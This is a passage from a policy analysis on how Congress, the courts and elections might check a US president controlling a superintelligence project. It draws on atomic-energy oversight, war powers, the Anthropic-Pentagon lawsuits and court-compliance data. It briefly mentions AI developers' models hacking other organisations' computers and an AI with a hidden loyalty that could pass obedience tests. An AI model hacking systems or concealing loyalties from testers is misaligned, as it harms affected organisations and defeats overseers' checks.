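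The Senate can confirm or reject officials only if the president submits their names. He can avoid submitting names for months by appointing acting officials, or for good by running the project from the White House, where most senior staff, including the national security adviser, don't need confirmation.

Senators can use confirmation hearings to get promises from nominees as well as to decide whether to confirm them. At his hearings in 1973, Elliot Richardson promised the Senate that he would protect the Watergate prosecutor's independence, and he later resigned rather than break that promise. Senators could ask the head of a superintelligence project for similar promises, such as never to train a system that puts the president's orders above the law. Such a promise would work only if that person cared about keeping it and the president still needed someone in the job.

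### The double black box

Most of Congress's current access to secrets dates from the 1970s. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry of 1975 and 1976, found that intelligence agencies had opened Americans' mail, copied their telegrams and plotted to kill foreign leaders. Congress then set up a permanent intelligence committee in each chamber, created a special court to approve spying inside the country, and later required presidents to report covert action (secret operations to influence events abroad).

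These reforms helped, but the executive still controls how many people in Congress learn a secret. A president can limit notice of a sensitive covert action to eight congressional leaders. The Pentagon runs "special access programs" for its most sensitive weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) says these might cover new weapons designed by powerful AI. The defence secretary can waive normal reporting for such a programme, and then only four people on each of the defence and intelligence committees receive the information: the chair, the senior member of the other party and two members of staff.

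In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the top Democrat on the Senate's intelligence committee, learned in a briefing that the National Security Agency was spying on Americans without warrants. He wasn't allowed to consult his staff or a lawyer. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and couldn't properly evaluate the programme. He kept a sealed copy of the letter. The executive had, in a sense, informed Congress, but Rockefeller could do almost nothing about the programme. The public learned of it from a newspaper more than two years later.

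The agencies can also watch the people who oversee them. Senate staff investigating the CIA's treatment of prisoners worked on computers that the CIA had supplied. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that CIA employees had improperly searched those computers. A committee that used the project's AI to examine the project would be open to the same kind of monitoring, and might never discover it.

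Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, argues in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that AI adds a second barrier to oversight of national security decisions. These decisions are already a "black box" to outsiders because they are secret. Many AI systems are also black boxes, because even their programmers can't fully explain why they produce a particular answer. Suppose an AI system identifies a person as a threat and an agency acts on it. A legislative committee may not learn that this happened. Even if it does, and the agency wants to cooperate, the officials who brief it may be unable to say why the system chose that person.

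Patel (2025) writes in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, that legislators may not know why a weapon failed, how autonomously it acted, or whether an AI system wrote an important intelligence report. They may therefore not know which incidents to investigate. Deeks also doubts that many of them want to investigate, since both parties think AI is key to competition with China. In a March 2026 lecture, she called oversight by Congress and the courts imperfect and reactive, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

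Deeks wants Congress to pass a law on high-risk national security AI, modelled on the covert action law, and to set up a joint committee with permanent expert staff. Congress had such experts in its Office of Technology Assessment until it closed the office in 1995 to save money. Patel supports more reporting but thinks the covert action rules would be hard to copy, because they assume a distinct event, such as a raid, that somebody approves on a particular day. An AI system that helps to run a battlefield may work continuously, so Congress would have to define which of its millions of outputs count as decisions worth reporting.

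The difficulty of seeing how an AI system reasons may be less of an obstacle than it sounds. Congress judges generals by their records and results, without being able to see inside their heads. An AI system is in one way easier to examine, because investigators can run it thousands of times on invented cases to see whether it would obey an illegal order. They can do this only if they have the system and someone who understands it. A system with a well-hidden loyalty might still pass, but secrecy would prevent Congress from testing it at all.

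### What happened with the atomic bomb

The wartime atomic project cost about $2 billion, and the army hid the money in its budget under vague headings such as "expediting production". In June 1943 a Senate committee that investigated waste in the war effort began asking about a huge plant in Washington state. Secretary of War Henry Stimson telephoned the committee's chairman, Harry Truman, and said that the plant was part of a secret project, and Truman agreed to leave it alone. He did not learn what the plant was for until April 1945, when he became president.

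Eventually the project grew too expensive to hide from everyone. In February 1944 Stimson and two colleagues told three leaders of the House about the bomb, and a few leading senators heard about it that June. These congressional leaders got the money approved without a debate. In early 1945 Albert Engel, a Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, threatened to raise questions in public. The army persuaded him to wait and later let him and four other members visit its plant in Tennessee.

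Congress had some power over the project because the army needed its money and had to let a few members in on the secret to get it. Congressional leaders chose to use that power to protect the secret. That was understandable in the middle of a world war, and members of Congress who believed that China was about to build superintelligence might well do the same.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act, created a civilian commission and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The committee had nine members from each chamber, and no more than five of the nine from either chamber could belong to the same party. The law required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities, so the commission had to report even if the committee did not know what to ask.

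Two scholars who studied the committee in the 1960s, Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, thought it was probably the most powerful in the history of Congress. Unlike other joint committees, it could write bills. Both chambers sent it nearly everything about atomic energy, so the commission couldn't play one committee off against another. Members served for many years and had expert staff with security clearances. From 1954 the commission also needed the committee's approval for new construction, and later for its whole budget.

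Some of the committee's members also toured NATO bases in Europe in late 1960 and were alarmed by how weakly the United States guarded its nuclear weapons there. At one base, a single American soldier with a rifle guarded German fighter-bombers that were ready to take off with American nuclear bombs attached. The members reported this to President Kennedy in early 1961. In 1962 he ordered electronic locks for the weapons in Europe so that nobody could use them without a code.

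The committee's record is the best evidence that a legislature can oversee a secret and highly technical project, but the committee rarely tried to stop anything. It usually wanted more than the executive did, including more reactors, nuclear submarines and the hydrogen bomb. Its critics came to see it as a promoter of nuclear power, and Congress abolished it in 1977. It never gained any say over when a president could use the weapons. Its members also kept its secrets from the rest of Congress, which mostly had to trust them. We know that the committee could get information and improve safety, but we don't know what would have happened if it had ordered a determined president to shut a programme down.

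Congress also had the advantage of writing the law after the war had ended, with the support of a president who wanted civilian control. A superintelligence project might not have a comparable pause between building the system and depending on it. Bombs are also easier to oversee than AI, because inspectors can count them and see who is near them, whereas someone can copy an AI model without anything going missing.

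In late 2026, the Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* called for a joint committee on AI. The committee's power would depend largely on whether the law gave it the old committee's right to information and control of the budget.

### War powers

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 was Congress's most ambitious attempt to control how presidents use force. It requires a president who sends troops into hostilities to tell Congress within 48 hours and, unless Congress approves, to withdraw them after 60 days, with up to 30 more for a safe exit. Nixon vetoed it, and the House overrode him by 284 votes to 135, four more than it needed, less than three weeks after Nixon forced out the Watergate prosecutor.

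The War Powers Resolution has not forced a president to end a war. It originally let Congress order troops home by a vote that the president couldn't veto, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Chadha* undermined that power. Congress then had to use resolutions that a president can veto, and Trump vetoed one on the war in Yemen in 2019 and another on Iran in 2020. Both times the Senate fell well short of overriding him.

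Presidents have also argued that the law doesn't apply. According to Patell and Guest, the Obama administration said in 2011 that air strikes on Libya were not "hostilities", so the 60-day limit never began. Government lawyers said in 2018 that strikes on Syria were not a war in the constitutional sense, and the Trump administration took a similar view of its 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites.

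These arguments would be easier to make with superintelligence. Bills to replace the resolution, none of which passed, would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict". One defined this as combat involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. Patell and Guest point out that an AI-enabled first strike might meet neither condition, since it could be over in an afternoon without any soldier taking part. A better definition would help, but even a perfect one would only require the president to consult Congress first, and the attack could start and finish while its members were travelling to Washington.

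The resolution may have had some effect that is hard to see. Presidents usually send the reports, and some have probably kept operations short to avoid a fight with Congress. Cutting off funds has worked better, as it did in Cambodia. In 1993, after 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Somalia, Congress cut off funds for the mission from the end of March 1994, and the troops were home by then. But President Clinton had already agreed to withdraw them, so the case is weaker evidence that funding cutoffs work.

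### What the new Congress plans to do

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and can issue subpoenas from 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Levinson and Pildes would expect this change of party control to matter a lot. CBS News' *Democrats retake House majority after 4 years* says the outgoing Republican majority gave up much of its legislative authority to the administration. CBS News expects the new House to investigate the Trump family's business dealings, immigration enforcement and the president's pardons.

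Democrats' comments on AI have so far been mainly about companies. At a hearing on 2 December, members of the House Oversight Committee promised to investigate AI developers after a series of incidents in which the developers' models hacked into other organisations' computers. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) also describes the SAFE AI Act, proposed by two Democrats and a Republican. It would make companies publish safety plans and disclose how they use AI to do AI research, with civil penalties for violations.

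Such rules would give Congress more information about what the strongest systems can do, which it needs no matter who runs them. But they would not restrain a president, and some proposals would give the executive more power. One House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). There are good safety reasons for this power, but a president could also threaten to use it against a company that refused to cooperate.

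An inquiry into Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for advanced AI, bears more directly on the executive's own conduct. In November the company reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, and its board said it had received "input from senior levels" of the government. Hendrix and Jackson quote Democrats who want to know what part Trump played, and Republican Senator John Curtis, who asked, "Who in our government weighed in?" Senator Andy Kim wants Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify under oath, but Lutnick had already come off the witness list for a Senate hearing on 3 December. The inquiry should be an early test of whether Congress can find out how a president influences an AI company when there is no contract or order to subpoena.

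Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, published his priorities the day after the election. *Smith Statement on HASC Democrats' Priorities for the 120th Congress* (House Armed Services Committee Democrats, 2026) does not mention AI. In it, Smith promises to examine the war with Iran, which he calls illegal, as well as military contracts, the use of troops in American cities and the removal of officers for lack of loyalty. He also wants to bring back a subcommittee for investigations. This oversight could help more than another hearing on AI, because officers willing to refuse an unlawful order are one of the checks that a president with AI would need to get around. Smith was wary of impeachment in May, but *Why a Top House Democrat Now Supports Impeaching Trump and Hegseth* (Popli, 2026) reports that he now supports impeaching both the president and Defense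 Secretary Pete Hegseth.

The annual defence bill deals with government AI more directly. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft would turn much of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons into law, so the department could no longer drop those rules by itself. People would have to be able to supervise the weapons and shut them down, and the weapons would have to record how they chose their targets. The department would also have to track failures and near misses. The draft would bar AI from making the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

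A Republican-controlled committee accepted this text, which mostly follows a bill by two Democrats, so at least some limits on military AI have support in both parties. The target records could help investigators if Congress can get them. But the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and it protects Americans from surveillance less specifically than other Democratic proposals would. The office that would test the weapons faces a two-thirds cut in the Pentagon's latest budget request. The draft's central safeguard is a human commander who takes responsibility for the use of force, but that commander answers to the president.

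Another part of the Senate bill would limit the Pentagon's purchases of company shares and require briefings about them, according to *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026). In late October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put strong limits on military AI in the final version, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

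Congress has reporting rules for covert action, some cyber operations, foreign surveillance and the use of troops. None of them applies to a classified operation just because it uses AI, so an agency could make AI central to its work without having to tell Congress.

Even a determined majority may be too slow. Eric Burlison, a Republican on the Oversight Committee, asked at the December hearing what use a regulation would be if it took two or three years to write and the technology had changed completely by then. He was urging caution about regulating companies, but his point applies at least as much to a secret government project. Congress can start an investigation sooner than it can pass a law, but investigations depend on officials answering. Democrats say they will go to court if the White House tries to avoid their subpoenas (Bullis, 2026, *Democrats pledge ‘aggressive’ oversight agenda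 of Trump*).

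## Can courts constrain the project?

If House Democrats sue over their subpoenas, they will face the same hurdles as anyone who takes a president to court. A judge must be able to hear the case and must then rule against the executive, often after its lawyers have said that national security is at stake. Somebody must also carry out the ruling, and as Hamilton pointed out, the people who do so usually work for the executive.

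### The steel mills

In 1952 a group of steel companies cleared all three hurdles in eight weeks. On 8 April, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills just before a strike would have closed them. He said the army could not do without steel. He relied on no statute, and in 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to let presidents seize factories during strikes. The companies sued Sawyer. A government lawyer told the trial judge that only elections and impeachment limited the president's power.

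The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman on 2 June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Roosevelt or Truman had appointed each of the nine justices, and two of Truman's appointees voted against him. He returned the mills the same day, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

Lawyers now mostly remember the case for a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the majority. He argued that a president's power depends on what Congress has said:

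1. If Congress has authorised the act, the president's power is at its greatest.
2. If Congress has said nothing, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result depends on the circumstances.
3. If the act goes against the will of Congress, the president's power is "at its lowest ebb". He can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot limit.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. He also rejected the argument that a president can take over factories because he commands the armed forces, writing that this role did not make Truman "Commander in Chief of the country, its industries and its inhabitants". But he doubted that judges could rescue a passive legislature, and warned that "only Congress itself can prevent power from slipping through its fingers".

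The Court has since made the second category more favourable to presidents. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), it upheld parts of the deal that freed the American hostages in Iran. No statute clearly authorised those parts, but Congress had long tolerated similar deals. If Congress knew about an AI project and did not object, a president could argue that it had consented.

### Applying Jackson's test to AI laboratories

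A president who sent officials to take over AI companies without citing any law would be in much the same legal position as Truman. Citing the Defense Production Act would strengthen that position, but perhaps by less than people assume.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally allowed the government to requisition property. Truman's lawyers admitted that he had not met its conditions when he seized the steel mills in 1952, and Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The act still lets a president make companies accept government orders and fill them first, and allocate materials, services and facilities. A demand for priority use of a company's data centres fits these powers fairly well. It is much less clear that a president could make a company train a model it does not want to build, or accept contract terms it has refused.

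| What the president does | What Congress has said | Likely position in court |
|---|---|---|
| Demands priority access to computers under the Defense Production Act | Authorised it | Strong |
| Uses the same act to take over the laboratories completely | Allowed some control, but let the requisition power lapse | Disputed |
| Takes them over without citing any law | Nothing directly about AI | Weak, though emergencies help |
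| Takes them over after Congress has forbidden it | Opposed it | Very weak |
| Runs a project that Congress founded and funds | Authorised it | Strong, unless a particular act breaks another law |

The last row matters most for a government-run project. Jackson's test works well against a president who tries to take something Congress has not given him. Once Congress has given him the project, the test is little help, and a plaintiff has to find a specific unlawful use of the project. A president can also avoid the test by getting the owners to agree, as the fictional president in *AI 2027* does.

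### Getting a case heard

The steel companies had no trouble getting into court, because they owned the mills and Truman had announced the seizure on national radio and television, but someone harmed by a secret AI project may not know that it exists.

Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have standing, which means that the defendant has injured them or is about to, and that a ruling could remedy the injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged a surveillance law because they thought the government was probably intercepting their calls to people abroad. The Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that they could not sue, because they could not show that the government had intercepted their own calls or certainly would. They could not get that proof because it was secret. A little over three months later, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's leaks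 about how much the government was collecting.

Plaintiffs with an obvious injury may still lose if the evidence is secret. Three civilians died in 1948 when a bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and their widows sued. The air force refused to hand over its accident report, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted its claim of "state secrets" privilege without reading the report. The report, made public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained little or nothing about the equipment. The privilege can also end a case altogether, as it did in 2007 for Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen whom the CIA had apparently imprisoned by mistake.

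Judges also decline to answer "political questions", which they think the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to decide whether the United States had been wrong to bomb a Sudanese medicine factory in 1998. Courts would probably also refuse to decide a similar case brought by the owners of a building that a military AI system had chosen as a target.

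None of these doctrines keeps courts out of national security completely. Between 2004 and 2008, the Supreme Court ruled against the Bush administration in four cases about wartime prisoners. But lawyers in those cases knew who the prisoners were and where the government was holding them.

Congress can make it easier to sue by writing a right to judicial review into a statute. It did so in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the government exclude risky suppliers. An excluded company has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the decision (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic used that right in March 2026.

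### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company's terms for the Pentagon allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited others, including mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

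In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording, "any lawful use", into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that surveillance law had not been written with AI in mind. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

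Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

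The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during a six-month phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The only analysis behind it was a four-page memo that Under Secretary Emil Michael had written after both announcements. On 4 March Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

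Hegseth had relied on two different procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

#### The ruling in California

Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded the procurement law, which let him exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems but not organise a boycott.

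Much of the case depended on how Claude works. Michael told the court in March that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. Anthropic's technical staff replied that a deployed model is a fixed copy that the company cannot access, and the government offered no evidence against this. Michael dropped the claim in his next statement, a week later. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. It also said it no longer trusted the company, partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

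Lin accepted that judges owe the executive deference on national security, but she did not think this required her to believe a reason that the government's own conduct contradicted. Since the designation, officials had discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency was reportedly already using it. When Lin asked at the hearing whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

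Anthropic lost one claim, which rested on *Youngstown*. It argued that neither the Constitution nor any statute allowed Trump to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin replied that under a 1994 precedent, *Dalton v. Specter*, a president does not violate the Constitution merely by exceeding his authority under a statute. Anthropic had mentioned some statutes in passing but had not shown that Trump clearly lacked the power. *Youngstown* is therefore harder to use than its fame suggests. Lin did follow it in directing her orders at the agencies and not at the president, much as the steel companies had sued Sawyer rather than Truman.

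#### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the supply of military AI during a war (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

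On 25 September the appeals court upheld the exclusion by 2 votes to 1 (No. 26-1049). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that they found the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing Claude as a risk, because its restrictions had more than once stopped government users from doing their work. They also found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation. Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary of war "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

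The two courts saw some of the same facts very differently. One of the refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency had been using an ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic worked quickly to fix the problem.

Much of the appeal depended on the wording of the 2018 act, which defines a supply chain risk with verbs such as "sabotage", "manipulate" and "deny". *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority did not think these words required a bad motive, so a company could qualify as a risk because of "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

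Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who subvert equipment by deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce terms that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Her reading seems better for a law about sabotage, since Anthropic had stated its terms openly and the Pentagon had accepted them for some time.

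The party of the president who appointed each judge does not fully explain the result. President Biden appointed Lin, and Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) notes that Trump appointed Katsas and Rao. But George H. W. Bush, a Republican, appointed Henderson to the D.C. Circuit.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November.

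#### How far the case goes

The government has a reasonable argument about who should decide how to fight a war. Joel Thayer, who wrote the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, says in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but should not become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Many people who distrust this president would still not want military operations to need a software company's approval. But the Pentagon could have acted on that view by changing suppliers, without stopping contractors from buying Claude for their own unrelated work.

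The California case shows that a judge can examine a national-security claim about AI, find its technical basis wrong and block the resulting penalties within a month. Judge Lin could do this because Anthropic had engineers who understood Claude and did not work for the government. Anthropic also had money for lawyers, a clear injury and a public record containing many angry posts by the officials it was suing.

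A project that the state already owns would have no such plaintiff. The people who knew how the model worked would be government employees or contractors, and there would be no contract terms to dispute. If the project dropped a rule against mass surveillance of Americans, it would harm millions of people, but few could prove it. *Clapper* suggests that their cases would fail before a judge considered whether the surveillance was lawful.

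Anthropic's court victory did not protect Americans from the uses of AI that the company objected to. Judge Lin's order allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude and buy from another company, and OpenAI had announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. Lin protected a company's right to refuse such uses and to say why, but she was not asked to decide whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance.

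Judges may also find it harder to rule against the executive as the technology gets more complicated. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, quotes Justice John Paul Stevens during a technical dispute about pollution: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo thinks AI could help by letting judges question an enormous record with little effort and test the assumptions behind a decision. He wants agencies to keep a file on each AI system they use, covering its purpose, its test results and every change of version. Such a file would help a court review a benefits decision, but it would help less if it were classified or if the only AI able to understand the system belonged to the executive.

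### A wider power to dismiss officials

Courts can also strengthen the president. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that President Trump could dismiss Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without giving any of the reasons the law required. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal.

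Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the commission exercises executive power and "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive", as quoted in the law firm Gibson Dunn's summary, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the majority had turned the president's duty to carry out the laws into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

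The Federal Reserve is so far the only clear exception. In an earlier order, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*, the Court had called it a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" with its own historical tradition. On the same day as *Slaughter*, the justices voted 5 to 4 to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss, keep her post while her lawsuit continues. They ruled on the narrow ground that the administration had not let her argue her case before trying to dismiss her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

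Other exceptions may follow from the wording. Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*, another law firm's summary, describes the ruling as covering the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. That description excludes judges and congressional officials such as auditors. It also excludes ordinary civil servants, but many of them have lost protection in another way. Caputo notes that in 2026 the administration created a new category of career officials whom it can dismiss at will.

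An agency running a superintelligence project would almost certainly exercise executive power, so Congress probably could not protect its director from dismissal. The independent commission in Senator Sanders's bill looks vulnerable for the same reason. The democratic argument for Roberts's view is that voters can at least hold a president responsible for what agencies do. But under that view, the president could also dismiss the head of the project for obeying a judge.

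### How often has the administration obeyed?

Courts have issued hundreds of orders against Trump administration officials since January 2025. Several people have tried to count how often the officials complied, using very different methods.

In July 2025 *The Washington Post* reviewed 337 lawsuits against the administration and found that judges had ruled against it in 165. In 57 of those, or about 35 per cent, officials were accused of defying the court or frustrating its oversight. Some of the accusations may be unfounded, so the true share of violations may well be lower. The *Post* reported that judges had often agreed with the accusers but had not yet punished anyone.

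Judges and government lawyers produced narrower counts in immigration cases. In January 2026 Patrick Schiltz, Minnesota's chief federal judge and a conservative appointed by President George W. Bush, reported that the immigration agency ICE had violated 96 court orders in 74 cases since the start of that month. He did not report how many orders the agency had obeyed, so his count gives no rate. In February the Justice Department reviewed roughly 550 detention cases in New Jersey and admitted more than 50 violations in about ten weeks, or around one for every ten cases. In some the government missed deadlines, and in others it moved prisoners after a judge told it not to.

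The administration's defenders say that it obeys court orders and that most of these lapses were honest mistakes by overworked lawyers. They also accuse district judges of overreaching, and the Supreme Court did side with the administration in most of the emergency appeals it brought in 2025. The lawyers were overworked, but the government had caused much of the workload by detaining so many people at once. Winning on appeal does not excuse earlier disobedience, because the law requires people to obey an order until a court lifts it.

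The administration has complied better with court rulings in some of its largest cases. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under a 1977 emergency law. He ended them and announced new ones under a different statute the same day. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government had complied with its order in the Anthropic case for more than five months.

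These cases suggest that officials delay, read orders narrowly or act carelessly more often than they openly refuse to comply. They are weaker evidence of how a president would respond to an order to shut down a superintelligence project. The order protecting Anthropic barely constrained the government, since the Pentagon could still change suppliers, and Trump could replace most of his tariffs. A president who believed that China would win the race to superintelligence if he obeyed would be much more tempted to defy the court.

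### Who carries out a judgment?

The US Marshals Service has a legal duty to carry out federal court orders, but it is part of the Justice Department. The president appoints its director and each district's marshal, and the attorney general can give them instructions. Nobody knows what most marshals would do if the attorney general told them to ignore a judge.

Even a marshal willing to enforce a court order might be unable to, because guards could keep him out of a data centre on a military base. In May 1861, at the start of the Civil War, the army imprisoned a Maryland man named John Merryman in Fort McHenry. Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered the fort's commander to bring Merryman to court. When the commander refused, Taney sent a marshal to bring him in, but the guards would not let the marshal through the gate. Taney wrote that he had met "a force too strong for me to overcome". President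 Lincoln did not comply, though the government released Merryman a few weeks later.

At other times the executive has supplied the force that courts lack. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas blocked a federal court order that allowed nine black students to attend a school in Little Rock, and President Eisenhower sent about 1,000 paratroopers to enforce it. Nobody has a comparable force to send when the president blocks a court order.

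Judges can hold officials in contempt of court. Civil contempt pressures people to obey, usually through fines that grow each day or jail until they comply. Criminal contempt punishes them for having disobeyed. The president can pardon criminal contempt, as Trump did in 2017 for Joe Arpaio, a former Arizona sheriff. A pardon probably does not cover civil contempt, because the person can end the penalty at any time by obeying.

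The law professor Nicholas Parrillo examined how judges have used the contempt power against federal agencies in *The Endgame of Administrative Law* (2018). He found that judges were fairly willing to declare an agency in contempt, but that higher courts almost always blocked fines and imprisonment. Officials still worked hard to avoid the declaration, because it shamed them in front of colleagues and other lawyers. Shame is a real sanction, of the kind Weingast's model would predict, but it works only on officials who care what other people think of them.

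A dispute from 2025 shows how slowly contempt proceedings can move. On 15 March Judge James Boasberg ordered the government not to hand over a group of Venezuelans it was flying to a prison in El Salvador, and to turn the planes round if necessary. The government handed them over anyway, and later argued that his written order did not cover people who had already left the country. In April Boasberg found probable cause for criminal contempt, but a divided appeals panel threw out that finding in August. He tried to resume his inquiry in November, and another panel paused it in December. By then nine months had passed since his order, and the prisoners had been free since July, when El Salvador sent them to Venezuela in an exchange.

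The rules let judges appoint other people to act. If the Justice Department declines to prosecute a criminal contempt, the judge can name a private lawyer to do it. Judges can also appoint someone other than a marshal to serve some orders. And if a party refuses to perform a specific act, the judge can have somebody else perform it, with the same legal effect. This works well for signing a deed, which requires only a signature, but it would not get the appointee past armed guards or provide the passwords to a model. After *Slaughter*, the government would also have a stronger argument that prosecution is executive work that only the president's subordinates may do.

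Contempt of court works best when an unlawful policy needs many people to carry it out, since each of them has to weigh the president's instructions against the risk of fines or jail. In the Anthropic case, the *Preliminary Injunction Order* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California bound the heads of the agencies, "their agents, officers, employees, representatives, successors, assigns" and anyone else acting with them. Thousands of people therefore had a personal reason to stop. If AI systems did the same work on the president's instructions, a judge might find only a few officials to threaten, and the president would probably have chosen them for their loyalty.

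## Can voters remove an executive that controls superintelligence?

A president can staff an AI project with loyal people but can't choose the roughly 155 million people who vote in a presidential election. Voters can remove an executive if they learn what it has done, they vote freely, officials count the votes honestly, and the loser hands over power. An executive could interfere with any of these four steps, and superintelligence would help it more with some than with others.

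### The midterm elections of 2026

In November 2026, American voters took both chambers of Congress from the president's party. Democrats won at least 258 of the 435 House seats, a sweep not seen since 1992, according to Associated Press' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). They also flipped nine Senate seats, their biggest midterm gain there since 1958, and will hold a 56 to 44 majority from January, according to Associated Press' *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026).

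This is good evidence that elections still constrain the executive. The administration controlled the Justice Department and the armed forces, and its agencies had early access to the strongest AI models. President Trump had urged Texas to redraw its congressional districts in 2025 to gain Republicans up to five seats, but they still lost heavily. CBS News attributes the House result partly to anger about the cost of living, so voters evidently don't need to understand an AI project to punish the people in charge of it. But a president whose AI made most people richer might survive an election even after abusing that AI.

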